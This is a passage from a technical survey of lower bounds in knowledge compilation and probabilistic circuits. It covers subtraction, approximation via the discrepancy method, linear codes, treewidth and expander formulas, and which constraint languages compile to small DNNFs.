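Coefficients are a disadvantage for variables with more than two values. The generating polynomial then contains powers such as z² and z³, and Agarwal and Bläser prove that computing marginals is #P-hard if variables can have four values. This holds even without subtraction, since their proof uses a product of three-term sums, and the product's coefficients count the perfect matchings of a graph. If a circuit has a separate leaf for each value, one pass still gives its marginals.

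Determinantal point processes on their own are weaker than circuits with negative weights, because they can only make items less likely to occur together. Allowing simple changes of variables makes the comparison much harder. Agarwal and Bläser show that any tree-shaped arithmetic circuit is a determinantal point process in which each variable has been replaced by a weighted sum of variables and constants. Proving that circuits are still more powerful would require separating tree-shaped arithmetic circuits from those that share nodes, which has been an open problem for decades.

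Adding division to monotone circuits can also save an exponential number of nodes. *Sum-Product-Quotient Networks* proves this for circuits with nodes that divide a joint probability by a marginal to give a conditional probability.

### Easy marginals without a small circuit

Circuits with subtraction cover all the main models with easy marginals, which suggests a new version of the 2011 speculation. In this version, every function with polynomial-time marginals has a polynomial-size circuit if the circuit may subtract and only its final polynomial has to have the right form. Broadrick and colleagues raised this possibility and proved it false assuming FP ≠ #P, meaning that not every counting problem in #P has a polynomial-time algorithm. This assumption follows from P ≠ NP.

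Their function describes a system of parity equations. For every triple (i, j, k) of numbers from 1 to n, it has two extra bits, yᵢⱼₖ and zᵢⱼₖ, in addition to the bits x₁, …, xₙ. It is 1 if, for every triple,

yᵢⱼₖ + xᵢ + xⱼ + xₖ is odd, and yᵢⱼₖ + zᵢⱼₖ is odd.

Marginals are easy to compute. After we fix the known bits, Gaussian elimination modulo 2 shows whether the remaining equations have a solution. If they do, each independent equation halves the number of solutions.

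A small circuit would also let us solve the harder problem of counting the solutions with exactly k ones. If we replace every leaf xᵢ with t and every ¬xᵢ with 1, the output is a polynomial in t, and the coefficient of tᵏ is the total weight of the states with k ones. For the two items above, the polynomial is (1 + 2t + 0.36t²)/3.36, so the probability of choosing exactly one item is 2/3.36, or about 0.60.

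This question is #P-hard for the parity function. Setting yᵢⱼₖ to 0 forces xᵢ + xⱼ + xₖ to be odd, while leaving it free removes the condition, since yᵢⱼₖ can take whichever value is needed. We can therefore impose any set of such conditions on the x bits. Exactly one of yᵢⱼₖ and zᵢⱼₖ is 1, so these bits add n³ ones to every solution. The number of solutions with k + n³ ones is then the number of choices of x that satisfy the conditions and have k ones, and computing that number is #P-complete.

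The theorem applies only to families of circuits that an algorithm can write down in polynomial time. Ruling out small circuits that exist but are hard to find would require a stronger assumption.

Broadrick and colleagues also prove a partial converse. It concerns queries that multiply the weight of each state by a separate factor for each variable and then sum the results, as in a Bayesian update on uncertain evidence. If a machine that calculates with exact real numbers can answer all such queries about a function in polynomial time, the function has polynomial-size circuits. They leave open whether the same is true for ordinary computers.

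### What negative weights cost

In a smooth and decomposable monotone circuit, every node computes an unnormalised distribution over its scope, and every sum is a mixture. We can draw a random state in one downward pass by choosing a child at each sum with probability proportional to its weight times its total value. With negative weights, a node may compute a function that is negative at some states, and a child's negative weight doesn't define a probability of choosing it. We can still sample, but we have to draw one variable at a time and recompute a marginal before each draw.

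Subtraction also makes rounding errors a greater risk. If the positive part of a circuit is a billion times the final probability, subtracting the negative part removes about nine of the sixteen significant digits in standard computer arithmetic, leaving about seven. Monotone circuits don't lose precision this way because they never subtract.

Subtraction also makes it much harder to prove that circuits must be large, except for structured circuits, where rank still works. For other decomposable circuits, de Colnet and Mengel cite a nearly quadratic lower bound by Alon, Kumar and Volk, on the order of n²/(log n)² for n variables. Ignoring the constant, this is roughly half a million nodes for 10,000 variables, whereas the bounds for monotone circuits are exponential.

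An unconditional bound that is nearly quadratic doesn't exclude even circuits of size n². Stronger statements are possible under an assumption such as FP ≠ #P. The argument about permanents from the section on vtrees also covers circuits that subtract. It shows that, unless FP = #P, no efficient algorithm can construct decomposable circuits for the grids with exactly one 1 in each row and column.

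## Whether allowing small errors makes circuits small

Most of the lower bounds so far concern circuits that compute a function exactly. A model learned from data is only approximately right, so a circuit that approximates it closely should often be good enough. Some distributions, such as Chattopadhyay and colleagues' perturbed spanning-tree distribution, need a large monotone circuit only if the probabilities must be exact. Others need large circuits even when substantial errors are allowed.

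### What counts as close

Suppose that one person in 1,000 has a disease and a test detects 90% of cases. A model is correct except that it gives the test a detection rate of 10%.

| | True probability | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Disease, positive test | 0.0009 | 0.0001 |
| Disease, negative test | 0.0001 | 0.0009 |
| No disease | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, or 0.0008. The KL divergence is the average of ln(P/Q) over states drawn from the true distribution P, or about 0.0018. Q is an excellent model by both measures, but its probability of having the disease and testing positive is wrong by a factor of nine. A doctor who uses Q to find how likely a sick patient is to test positive gets 10% instead of 90%.

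Leland and Choi generalize this example. If we divide the probabilities inside a rare event by a constant and rescale the rest, both distances shrink to zero as the event becomes rarer, while the factor stays the same.

A stricter measure requires the circuit to approximate every marginal within a factor of 1 + ε. The error in each state's probability is then at most ε times the smaller of the true and approximate values, so the total variation distance is at most ε/2.

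KL divergence lies between the two in strictness. It is at least twice the square of the total variation distance, so a small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation distance, but not the reverse. For example, if the model gave sick patients no chance of a positive test, the total variation distance would be only 0.0009, but the KL divergence would be infinite.

If an approximation is within total variation distance ε of the true distribution, every marginal is off by at most ε, and so is the probability of the most probable state. For a Bayesian network, the guarantee on marginals adds little, since random sampling already estimates them to within a small absolute error. The guarantee on the most probable state is often uninformative, because with hundreds of variables every state may have a probability far below ε.

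Martens and Medabalimi's spanning-tree theorem rules out small circuits that come arbitrarily close to the distribution at every state, but it does not establish how large a small circuit's error must be. The smallest error that small circuits can reach might shrink quickly as the graph grows.

### Shallow networks and fixed vtrees

For three-layer networks, Martens and Medabalimi allow a constant error. The network has to approximate the uniform distribution on the strings where EQUAL is 1, which are those whose two halves are equal. It may put up to a quarter of its probability on wrong strings if the probabilities of the correct strings all lie between a/2 and a for some number a. Its second layer still needs at least 2^(n/2−2)/3 nodes. For n = 40, that is about 87,000 nodes, while a four-layer network computes EQUAL exactly with 141 nodes.

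The proof uses the lemma that adding a matrix D to the K × K identity matrix gives a matrix of rank at least (K − Δ)/2, where Δ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of D.

Let K be 2^(n/2), and divide the network's value matrix by a. The diagonal entries then lie between ½ and 1, so their differences from the identity's diagonal entries sum to at most K/2. The correct strings have a total probability of at least ¾, so a is at least 3/(4K), and the off-diagonal entries sum to at most K/3. Therefore Δ is at most 5K/6, and the rank is at least K/12, which is the bound in the theorem.

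A simple argument improves the lemma's bound to K − Δ. At most Δ rows of D have absolute values that sum to 1 or more. We delete those rows and the matching columns from the changed matrix. In every remaining row, the diagonal entry is larger than the sum of the absolute values of the others. Such a matrix has full rank, because in any weighted sum of its columns, the column whose weight is largest in absolute value contributes a diagonal entry that the other columns can't cancel. A three-layer network within total variation distance ε of the uniform distribution on these strings therefore needs at least (1 − 2ε)2^(n/2) nodes in its second layer.

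The improved lemma also shows that a fixed vtree can still force a circuit to be large when small errors are allowed. The example is the uniform distribution on the inputs that satisfy shifted equality. For any vtree, some node's partition separates at least 4n/9 of the n matching pairs on average over the shifts, so at least two sevenths of the shifts have 2n/9 or more separated pairs. If a structured circuit is within ε of the distribution, at least one of these shifts has at most 3.5 times the average error. We fix that shift, then fix the values of the pairs that the partition doesn't separate, choosing them to minimize the remaining error. This leaves an identity matrix with at least 2^(2n/9) rows, plus errors that sum to at most 7ε times the number of rows. A structured circuit with two children per node therefore needs at least (1 − 7ε)2^(2n/9) nodes. For n = 90 and ε = 0.05, this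 is about 680,000, compared with 24,765 for an exact decomposable circuit.

### Approximate compilation

For logical circuits, closeness means agreeing on most inputs. *Lower Bounds for Approximate Knowledge Compilation* distinguishes two versions. A weak ε-approximation of a Boolean function f is wrong on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. A strong ε-approximation is wrong on at most ε times the number of inputs that satisfy f.

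The difference matters when f is rarely true. For n = 40, EQUAL is true on about one input in a million, so a circuit that always outputs false is an excellent weak approximation but a useless strong one, with ε = 1. A strong approximation with a small ε also gives the number of satisfying inputs to within a fraction ε.

Allowing small errors can make an OBDD exponentially smaller. A knapsack function checks whether a weighted sum of the input bits stays below a limit. Some knapsack functions need exponentially large OBDDs, but Gopalan and colleagues showed in 2011 that all of them have strong ε-approximations by OBDDs of size polynomial in n and 1/ε. In 2020, Chubarian and Turán extended this result to tree-augmented naive Bayes classifiers, in which each feature may depend on the class and on one other feature.

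The lower bounds come from the discrepancy method, which counts errors. If a small d-DNNF approximates f, its satisfying inputs form a union of a few disjoint balanced rectangles. We start with the circuit that always outputs false, whose errors are the satisfying inputs of f, and add the rectangles one at a time. Each rectangle corrects some errors and introduces others. If no rectangle reduces the number of errors by more than Δ, then K rectangles reduce it by at most KΔ, so a good approximation needs many rectangles when Δ is small relative to the number of satisfying inputs of f.

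For weak approximation, the hard functions have the form xᵀAy mod 2, where x and y are lists of n bits and A is a matrix whose large square submatrices all have high rank. Every balanced rectangle contains almost as many inputs where the function is 0 as where it is 1, so any d-DNNF that is wrong on a fraction ε < ½ of the inputs has 2^Ω(n) nodes. At ε = ½ a constant suffices, because either "always true" or "always false" is right on at least half the inputs. Bollig, Sauerhoff and Wegener proved the bound for OBDDs in 2002.

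The hard functions for strong approximation are linear codes. A linear code is the set of n-bit strings that satisfy m given parity equations, such as "x₁ + x₄ + x₇ is even". In this case m = n/100, and the equations are chosen so that at least m − 1 of them remain independent when restricted to any third of the variables.

Suppose a balanced partition splits the variables into Y and Z. An assignment to Y gives one parity bit for each of the m equations, according to whether its contribution is odd or even, and so does an assignment to Z. A string belongs to the code exactly when the two lists of parity bits agree. If we sort the rows and columns of the value matrix by these lists, the 1s form separate blocks along the diagonal. Each block contains at most 4 · 2^(n−2m) strings, while the code has at least 2^(n−m).

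A rectangle that reaches into several blocks must also include wrong strings from the areas between them. The paper shows that outside its largest block, such a rectangle includes at least as many wrong strings as correct ones. It therefore reduces the number of errors by at most the size of one block, and a strong ε-approximation needs at least (1 − ε)2^m/4 rectangles for any ε < 1. With 3,000 variables and ε = ½, that is about 134 million rectangles. However, always outputting false is a nearly perfect weak approximation.

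The method doesn't work for DNNFs without determinism, because their rectangles may overlap. Many rectangles can then contain the same wrong string, which counts as only one error in the function. The paper left open how to prove lower bounds for these DNNFs.

### Deterministic probabilistic circuits

Leland and Choi apply the discrepancy method to probabilistic circuits for the distribution from the section on determinism, in which the probability of an n × n matrix is proportional to the number of Sauerhoff's two tests that it passes. A decomposable circuit of size O(n²) computes this distribution exactly. A circuit that is both decomposable and deterministic needs 2^Ω(n) nodes, even to approximate the distribution to within a total variation distance of slightly less than 1/16.

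The argument starts with a set of matrices that approximates Sauerhoff's function Sₙ and is a union of disjoint balanced rectangles. If many rows are mixed under a rectangle's partition, then by the balance argument from the section on determinism, about as many matrices in the rectangle pass both tests as pass only the column test. Likewise, about as many pass only the row test as fail both.

The matrices that fail both tests are errors, and they cancel the gain from the matrices that pass only the row test. The net reduction in errors is therefore about twice the number of matrices that pass both tests. If many columns are mixed instead, the same holds with the two tests swapped.

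Only a quarter of all matrices pass both tests, so disjoint rectangles can correctly cover at most about half of all matrices, after subtracting those they wrongly cover. Since Sₙ is true for three quarters of all matrices, the set is wrong on at least about a quarter of them unless it contains exponentially many rectangles. This is no better than always outputting true.

To apply this to a distribution Q, we keep the matrices whose probability under Q is at least 2^(−n²)/2. Every matrix that passes a test has probability about 2^(−n²) or more under the target distribution, so each matrix on which the kept set disagrees with Sₙ adds at least about 2^(−n²)/2 to the sum of absolute differences. That sum is twice the total variation distance, so if the distance is below 1/16, the kept set is wrong on less than a quarter of all matrices.

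Two steps in Leland and Choi's written proof are wrong, but the theorem still holds. They treat the target as almost uniform on the matrices that satisfy Sₙ, but matrices that pass both tests are twice as probable as the others, so the target is at distance 1/6 from uniform. The comparison above does not use the uniform distribution.

They also claim that deleting edges from a deterministic circuit can remove exactly the improbable states. This fails for a simple product such as (0.9x₁ + 0.1¬x₁)(0.9x₂ + 0.1¬x₂). The state (0,0) has probability 0.01, but each of its edges also belongs to a state with probability 0.09, so deleting any edge to remove (0,0) also removes at least one other state.

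We can instead split each rectangle according to the values of its two factors. With polynomially many ranges of values for each factor, Q is almost constant on every piece, and we keep only the pieces where Q is large enough. These pieces are still disjoint balanced rectangles, and splitting increases the number of rectangles by at most a polynomial factor, so the lower bound remains exponential.

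### Circuits without determinism

The spanning-tree proof fails if we allow a constant error, because it relies on every term being zero on every set of edges that contains a triangle. In an approximate circuit, a term may be positive on such sets, as long as their total probability is small. Counting the trees on which each term is positive then gives no bound, since a constant term is positive on every tree. We would need to show that a term with most of its probability on trees can spread that probability over only a tiny fraction of the trees.

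Chattopadhyay and colleagues' discrepancy bound compares weights instead of supports, so it looks like a possible repair, but it applies only to the graphs made of two lanes with crossings. These graphs include an exponentially small share of all spanning trees, so a circuit could be completely wrong about them and still be very close to the uniform distribution. The results here leave open whether small monotone circuits can approximate that distribution.

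Linear codes give a lower bound on size. *Lower Bounds for Approximate Knowledge Compilation* uses them only against d-DNNFs, but the block structure also applies to smooth and decomposable monotone circuits. By the decomposition theorem, such a circuit is a mixture of k terms, and in each term the Y part and the Z part of a string are independent.

Suppose a term produces a string outside the code with probability e. The parity bits of its two parts then agree with probability 1 − e. Because the parts are drawn independently, they can agree that often only if both nearly always give the same parity bits. A short calculation shows that one block must contain at least 1 − 2e of the term's probability.

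If the circuit is within total variation distance ε of the uniform distribution on the code, it puts at most ε of its probability outside the code. Choosing the best block for each term therefore gives k blocks that together hold at least 1 − 2ε of the circuit's probability. But each block contains at most 4/2^m of the code, so the uniform distribution gives them at most 4k/2^m. These two probabilities can differ by at most ε, which gives

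k ≥ (1 − 3ε)2^m/4.

For 3,000 variables and ε = 0.1, a circuit with two children per node needs at least about 188 million nodes. Overlapping terms are not a problem here, because a sum adds the probabilities that each term gives to a wrong string, whereas an OR counts the string once.

The marginals of this distribution are easy to compute by Gaussian elimination, so the 2011 speculation fails even for approximate circuits.

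### Hard to find or non-existent

Leland and Choi also prove that, given a distribution, it is NP-hard to construct a model with tractable marginals whose total variation distance from that distribution is below ¼. This holds for every kind of model with tractable marginals, including circuits that subtract.

The proof uses a Boolean formula f on X₁, …, Xₙ and an extra variable Y. The distribution is uniform over the states where either Y = 1 and f is true, or Y = 0 and every Xᵢ is 1. If f is unsatisfiable, the probability that Y = 1 is zero. If f has M ≥ 1 satisfying states, the probability is M/(M + 1), which is at least ½. A model whose distance from this distribution is less than ¼ therefore gives Y = 1 a probability below ¼ if f is unsatisfiable and above ¼ otherwise. Computing this marginal of the model is thus enough to decide whether f is satisfiable. The same argument applies to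 any model with a KL divergence below ⅛.

The distributions in this proof have intractable marginals, so the theorem doesn't bear on the 2011 speculation. The theorem is also about finding models. Leland and Choi conclude that polynomial-size smooth and decomposable circuits can't approximate all distributions unless P = NP. A counting argument proves this without assuming P ≠ NP, because there are far too many distributions at pairwise distances of almost ½ for polynomial-size models to approximate them all.

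Counting arguments don't rule out small models for distributions with short descriptions, such as those given by a formula, and neither does NP-hardness. Every formula might have a small model that nobody can find efficiently. Such models wouldn't give an efficient algorithm for satisfiability, so their existence wouldn't imply P = NP.

Leland and Choi's proof does not yield the natural consequence, NP ⊆ P/poly, because it uses a different model for every formula, while P/poly allows only one circuit for each input length. P/poly contains the problems that polynomial-size Boolean circuits can solve, however hard those circuits are to find. Most researchers doubt that it contains NP, since the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse.

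To cover all formulas at once, we can add a bit for each possible clause of three literals, set to 1 if the formula contains that clause. The new distribution is uniform over all combinations of a formula and a state that meets the condition above. If this distribution had a small model with bounded relative error on every marginal, we could test any formula by fixing the clause bits and checking whether Y = 1 has positive probability. This would imply NP ⊆ P/poly.

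Total variation distance is too weak for this construction, because almost all combinations of clauses are unsatisfiable. With ten variables there are 960 possible clauses, and a model that always sets Y to 0 is within 2^(−110) of the distribution. We could give the hard formulas more weight, but the weights might have no short description, and a counting argument already shows that distributions without short descriptions can lack small models.

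For smooth and decomposable monotone circuits, linear codes show without any assumption that allowing small errors does not always make circuits small. A code can be described briefly by its m equations, but no small circuit comes close to the uniform distribution over its codewords. For decomposable circuits that allow subtraction and may split the variables in different ways, these results show only that good approximations are hard to find.

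## How large a circuit becomes when a given model is compiled

Most of the lower bounds so far concern functions designed to be hard. People who use knowledge compilation start with an existing model, such as a list of constraints or a Bayesian network, and want to know how large its circuit will be. The standard estimate depends on a graph that shows which variables interact.

Suppose a city's streets form a grid of k × k junctions, and every street between two neighbouring junctions needs a camera at one end or both. If xᵢ is 1 when junction i has a camera, the condition is an AND of clauses xᵢ ∨ xⱼ, one for each street. An AND of ORs of literals is called a CNF. This one is a monotone 2-CNF because it has no negations and two variables per clause.

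We can compile the model by reading its junctions row by row. At each junction, we need to know only whether the junctions to the left and above have cameras, so it is enough to remember the last k junctions. This memory has at most 2ᵏ states at each junction, and each state has at most two successors, so the circuit has on the order of k² · 2ᵏ nodes.

General-purpose compilers search for such savings automatically. *Compilation and Fast Model Counting beyond CNF* lists C2D, DSharp, miniC2D and D4, which all translate CNFs into d-DNNFs. Broadly, such a compiler picks a variable, simplifies the formula for each of its two values, and looks for parts that share no variables. It compiles those parts separately, joins them with an AND, and reuses the stored result when the same part recurs.

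### Treewidth

A tree decomposition of a graph arranges groups of its vertices, called bags, in a tree. The two ends of every edge of the graph must share a bag, and the bags that contain any one vertex must form a connected part of the tree. The width is the size of the largest bag minus 1, and the treewidth of the graph is the smallest width of any such decomposition.

A tree has treewidth 1, with one bag per edge. A cycle has treewidth 2, because each bag can hold the two ends of an edge plus one fixed vertex, and only graphs without cycles have treewidth 1. The k × k grid has treewidth k. If we number its vertices row by row, every run of k + 1 consecutive vertices can be a bag, since each vertex then shares a bag with the next one and with the one below it. This decomposition has width k, and none is narrower.

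The graph of a formula joins two variables if they occur in the same clause. For a Bayesian network, we join each variable to its parents and the parents to each other, so that each table's variables all appear together in some bag. A network in which some variable has 20 parents therefore has treewidth at least 20.

We compile a model with a tree decomposition by working from the leaves of the tree to its root. For every bag and every assignment to its variables, we create a node that covers the variables occurring only below that bag. Where two branches meet, we multiply their nodes. These products are decomposable because a variable that occurs in both branches must also be in the bag where they meet, where its value is already fixed. When a variable leaves the bags, we sum over its two values. A bag of w + 1 binary variables has 2^(w+1) assignments, so for n variables and treewidth w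 the circuit has n · 2^w nodes, up to a constant factor.

| Graph | Variables n | Treewidth w | n · 2^w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 900 | 1 | 1,800 |
| Cycle | 900 | 2 | 3,600 |
| 10 × 10 grid | 100 | 10 | 102,400 |
| 30 × 30 grid | 900 | 30 | about 966 billion |

A compiled circuit can be smaller than this estimate. In the camera problem, two neighbouring junctions can't both lack a camera, so most of the 2ᵏ memory states never occur. If we count only those that do, the total over all steps is about 15,000 for k = 10 and 2.2 billion for k = 30. Each extra column multiplies the number of states per step by about 1.6 instead of 2, so the number still grows exponentially.

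The input can also be an arbitrary Boolean circuit, with treewidth measured on the circuit's own graph. Given a tree decomposition of width k, the algorithm in *Connecting Width and Structure in Knowledge Compilation (Extended Version)* produces a structured d-DNNF in time proportional to the number of bags times 2^((4+ε)k), for any ε > 0. For k = 30, this upper bound exceeds 2¹²⁰ steps per bag.

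Finding a decomposition of minimum width is NP-hard. *Connecting Knowledge Compilation Classes and Width Parameters* cites an algorithm that runs in time linear in the number of vertices and exponential in the treewidth k, but it only guarantees a width of at most 5k + 4. For treewidth 30, the width could be as high as 154, which would make the circuit size estimate useless.

### Sparse formulas on expander graphs

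A square grid with n vertices has treewidth √n. An expander graph with n vertices has treewidth proportional to n, even if each vertex has only three neighbours. *On Compiling Structured CNFs to OBDDs* (2014) introduced formulas built from such graphs, with one clause xᵢ ∨ xⱼ per edge, and proved that their OBDDs are exponentially large. Each variable occurs in at most three clauses, so a formula with n variables has at most 1.5n clauses.

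In *A Strongly Exponential Separation of DNNFs from CNF Formulas*, Bova, Capelli and colleagues (2014) extended the result to DNNFs, which need 2^Ω(n) nodes for these formulas. The best earlier lower bound for any function of n variables was about 2^√n. Their theorem also settled a question left open by Darwiche and Marquis (2002), who could separate CNFs from DNNFs only by assuming that the polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse.

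The original proof counts the satisfying states that pass through particular nodes of the circuit. *A characterization of efficiently compilable constraint languages* gives a simpler argument for these formulas, based on rectangles. The argument uses an induced matching, a set of edges that share no vertices and have no other edges between their endpoints.

Suppose that a balanced partition separates the ends of m such edges, and take any rectangle of satisfying states for this partition. Let yz be one of the m edges. If the rectangle contained a state with y = 0 and another with z = 0, combining y's side of the first with z's side of the second would give a state in the rectangle with y = z = 0, which violates the clause y ∨ z. So the rectangle fixes at least one of y and z at 1, and the same holds for each of the m edges.

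Few satisfying states have all these variables equal to 1. In any state in the rectangle, we can set any of the m fixed variables to 0 and all their neighbours to 1. The result still satisfies the formula because the matching is induced, so no two of the fixed variables are neighbours.

If we change j of the m variables, at most 2^(3j) states in the rectangle lead to the same result, since each changed variable has three neighbours whose old values we have lost. Different choices of variables always lead to different results. Summing over all choices shows that the formula has at least (1 + 1/8)^m times as many satisfying states as the rectangle. Any cover therefore needs at least (9/8)^m rectangles, and a DNNF needs at least that many nodes.

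In the expander graphs from the section on vtrees, every balanced partition separates at least cn/81 suitable edges, where c is at most 1, so the lower bound is (9/8)^(cn/81) nodes. This bound grows exponentially in n, but for 10,000 variables it is at most about two million nodes. The support map extends the bound to every smooth and decomposable monotone circuit whose support is the set of satisfying states.

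### When high treewidth forces a large circuit

The expander formulas are one chosen family, but *Connecting Knowledge Compilation Classes and Width Parameters* proves lower bounds for every monotone formula whose arity and degree are bounded by a constant. The arity is the number of variables in the longest clause, and the degree is the largest number of clauses that contain any one variable. The results also cover DNFs, where a "clause" is an AND of variables. Pathwidth is the version of treewidth in which the bags form a line.

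| Monotone formula | Circuit | Smallest size |
|---|---|---|
| CNF | DNNF, structured or not | 2^Ω(treewidth) |
| CNF | nondeterministic OBDD | 2^Ω(pathwidth) |
| DNF | structured d-DNNF | 2^Ω(treewidth) |
| DNF | OBDD with at most one accepting path per input | 2^Ω(pathwidth) |

The DNF results require determinism because a monotone DNF whose clauses are ANDs of different variables is already a small DNNF. In the camera problem, the arity is 2 and the degree is at most 4, so every DNNF has size 2^Ω(k). The row-by-row method is therefore optimal up to a constant factor in the exponent.

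That constant may be very small. An earlier version of the theorem, in *Connecting Width and Structure in Knowledge Compilation (Extended Version)*, shows explicitly how the bound for OBDDs depends on the arity a and degree d. An OBDD's width is at least 2 to a power proportional to the pathwidth divided by a³d². For the grid, a³d² is 128. With k = 30, the pathwidth divided by 128 is about 0.23, even before we apply the unknown constant, so the theorem gives no useful bound for a city of that size.

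Without the conditions, treewidth can be high while the circuit is small. A single clause with n variables has treewidth n − 1, but its circuit has linear size, so the arity must be bounded. The AND of xᵢ ∨ xⱼ over all pairs of n variables has arity 2 and also has treewidth n − 1. It is true when at most one variable is 0, which a circuit of linear size can compute. Its degree is n − 1, so the degree must be bounded too. Replacing each clause of an expander formula with the condition xᵢ = xⱼ, which needs two clauses with negations, keeps the arity and degree bounded and the treewidth high. But the resulting formula has only two satisfying states, all 0s and all 1s, so its circuit is also small.

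### Long clauses and richer constraints

The incidence graph works better for a single long clause. It has one vertex for each variable and one for each clause, with an edge wherever a variable occurs in a clause, so a single clause gives a star, which has treewidth 1. Compilation still works because, once some of its variables have values, a clause is either satisfied or still needs one of the remaining variables to satisfy it. For each clause it contains, a bag needs to record only which of these two cases holds. *Parameterized Compilation Lower Bounds for Restricted CNF-formulas* reports that every CNF of size n and incidence treewidth k has a DNNF of size 2^O(k) · n.

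Other constraints also have few possible situations. For example, to check whether x₁ + … + xₙ is even, we need to remember only the parity of the sum so far. *Compilation and Fast Model Counting beyond CNF* extends the upper bound to systems of constraints that can each be in at most w situations, whichever variables we set first. If w is constant, we can compile a system of size s and incidence treewidth k into a d-DNNF in time 2^O(k) · poly(s).

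The same paper shows that w matters. Its hard systems encode ordered choices of k different vertices from a complete graph with N vertices. The variable xᵢ[uv] is 1 if u is the i-th choice and v is also chosen. Checking the constraint for each place requires tracking which vertex has appeared there and how many of that vertex's variables are 1, which makes about Nk situations. The incidence treewidth is O(k), yet every DNNF for these systems has size (N/k)^Ω(k).

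The proof of the lower bound starts with a rectangle that contains some sequence of choices S. The partition is chosen so that each part holds variables that identify at least a third of the places in S. Any other sequence in the rectangle must either agree with S on all the places in one part or use the same k vertices. Each rectangle therefore covers only a small share of the sequences, which gives a bound of ⅓(3N/k)^(k/3). For N = 1,000 and k = 30, a circuit over 30 million variables needs at least about 3 × 10¹⁹ nodes. The solutions are still easy to count, since there are N(N − 1)…(N − k + 1) of them.

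Modular treewidth is another attempt to improve on treewidth. It merges vertices that have the same neighbours before measuring the width. If 1,000 clauses all contain the same 1,000 variables, the incidence graph has treewidth 1,000, but merging reduces it to a single edge. Earlier work gave a compilation bound of n^O(k) for formulas of size n and cliquewidth k, a more general measure. For n = 1,000 and k = 10, nᵏ is 10³⁰, while 2ᵏ · n is about a million.

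Mengel's 2016 paper *Parameterized Compilation Lower Bounds for Restricted CNF-formulas* proves that the larger bound is unavoidable by constructing formulas of size n and modular treewidth k that need DNNFs of size n^Ω(k). Some formulas need DNNFs of size n^Ω(√k) even when k is the neighbourhood diversity, which is the number of groups of vertices with the same neighbours.

The hard formulas describe linear codes, with extra variables that record the running parity of each equation. Mengel groups the equations into k blocks of about log₂ N equations each, where N is the length of the strings, and writes each block's constraints so that every clause contains all the block's variables. Merging then leaves a narrow graph. But k log₂ N suitable equations require at least 2^(k log₂ N)/4 = Nᵏ/4 rectangles, while the formula has polynomial size. The extra variables don't make the circuit smaller,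 because removing them from a DNNF doesn't increase its size.

This result also limits programs that never output a circuit. Model counters such as sharpSAT and Cachet search in much the same way as a compiler, and the record of a run is a DNNF about as large as the running time. They therefore need time n^Ω(k) on these formulas, even with perfect caching and the best choice of branching variables. Gaussian elimination counts the same solutions easily. Mengel reports that a compiler whose target language includes parity equations produced much smaller output in experiments.

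### Constraints that always compile

We can also restrict the kinds of constraint rather than the graph. A constraint language is a finite set of allowed relations between variables with finitely many values. *A characterization of efficiently compilable constraint languages* determines exactly which constraint languages guarantee small DNNFs. For each language, either every system of constraints has a DNNF of linear size, which an algorithm can find in polynomial time, or some systems need a DNNF exponential in the size of the system. The proof uses no unproved assumption.

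To decide which case applies, we tabulate the possible pairs of values for each pair of variables x and y in a constraint, including any constraint we can build by combining others and dropping variables. If two rows and two columns of a table contain exactly three possible pairs, as for x ∨ y, the language can simulate the expander formulas. Otherwise, the possible pairs form separate blocks, and the language is easy if, within each block, the constraint splits into two independent parts, one containing x and the other containing y.

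Equality passes this test because its two possible pairs, (0,0) and (1,1), are separate blocks. The condition that x + y + z is even fails because all four values of the pair (x, y) are possible, so they form a single block, and z depends on both x and y. For two-valued variables, essentially only equalities and disequalities pass. Almost any realistic set of constraints can therefore produce hard systems, although a particular system may still be easy.

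The compiler for easy languages first splits the system into independent parts. When it fixes a variable in one part, every other variable in that part loses at least one possible value. With D possible values per variable, this can happen at most D times, and the resulting circuit has at most 2n · D^(2D+1) nodes. This bound is 64n for two values per variable and 524,288n for four.

Fewer languages always compile to small circuits when the circuits must follow a fixed vtree. An example is a relation on four variables x, y, u and v, each with the values a, b, c and d. It requires x = u and y = v when x and y are both in {a, b}, and x = v and y = u when they are both in {c, d}. No other combination is allowed. Systems built from this relation always have small unstructured circuits, but some need exponentially large structured ones because the pairing of variables changes with their values,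 much as in shifted equality.

### Tables with structure

The treewidth estimate for a Bayesian network treats every entry in every table as an unrelated number. The tables in real models often contain zeros, repeated values or other patterns, and a compiler can use these.

Suppose an alarm rings exactly when at least one of 20 independent sensors trips. The alarm's table has 2²⁰ rows, and the treewidth is 20. But all entries are 0 or 1, and a circuit that processes the sensors in order has to track only whether one has tripped so far, which takes fewer than 200 nodes. People often call such 0/1 entries in a table determinism, which is also the name of a property of circuits. If instead the probability of the alarm depends only on how many sensors have tripped, the table has at most 21 different rows, and a circuit that counts the tripped sensors needs fewer than 1,000 nodes.

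Context-specific independence means that two variables are independent once a third has a particular value, though not in general. Shifted equality is an extreme case. In its Bayesian network for 90-bit strings, each bit of y has 97 parents (all 90 bits of x and the 7 bits of the shift), so its table has 2⁹⁷ rows. But once we know the shift, each bit of y depends on only one bit of x. The circuit from the section on vtrees branches on the shift and has 24,765 nodes.

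Zhao, Melibari and Poupart (2015), in *On the Relationship between Sum-Product Networks and Bayesian Networks*, show that a Bayesian network can be exponentially larger than the equivalent circuit because of how its probability tables are written. They replace each table with an algebraic decision diagram, which tests variables one at a time, ends in a number, and stores identical parts only once. Any smooth and decomposable sum-product network of size s over N binary variables then becomes a Bayesian network of size O(Ns), with added hidden variables.

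The hidden variables correspond to the circuit's sum nodes, and each observed variable has the sum nodes above it as parents. If sums and products alternate, the resulting network's treewidth is therefore at least proportional to the circuit's depth. A deep circuit can evaluate a query in one pass even when the corresponding network has high treewidth. Zhao and colleagues recover the original circuit by running variable elimination, a standard inference method that sums out one variable at a time, on the decision diagrams.

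### A given model or any model that fits

Treewidth is a property of how a function is described, so another description of the same function can have a much lower treewidth. For example, the formula that requires xᵢ ∨ xⱼ for every pair of its n variables has treewidth n − 1, but a circuit that computes the same function by counting zeros up to 2 has constant treewidth. *Circuit Treewidth, Sentential Decision, and Query Compilation* therefore studies the smallest treewidth of any circuit for a function, and proves that a class of functions has bounded circuit treewidth exactly when its functions have SDDs of bounded width.

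If one formula for a function needs an exponentially large DNNF, so does every other formula for that function, because DNNF lower bounds apply to the function however it is described. But each bound concerns one exact function, and data rarely determine a distribution exactly.

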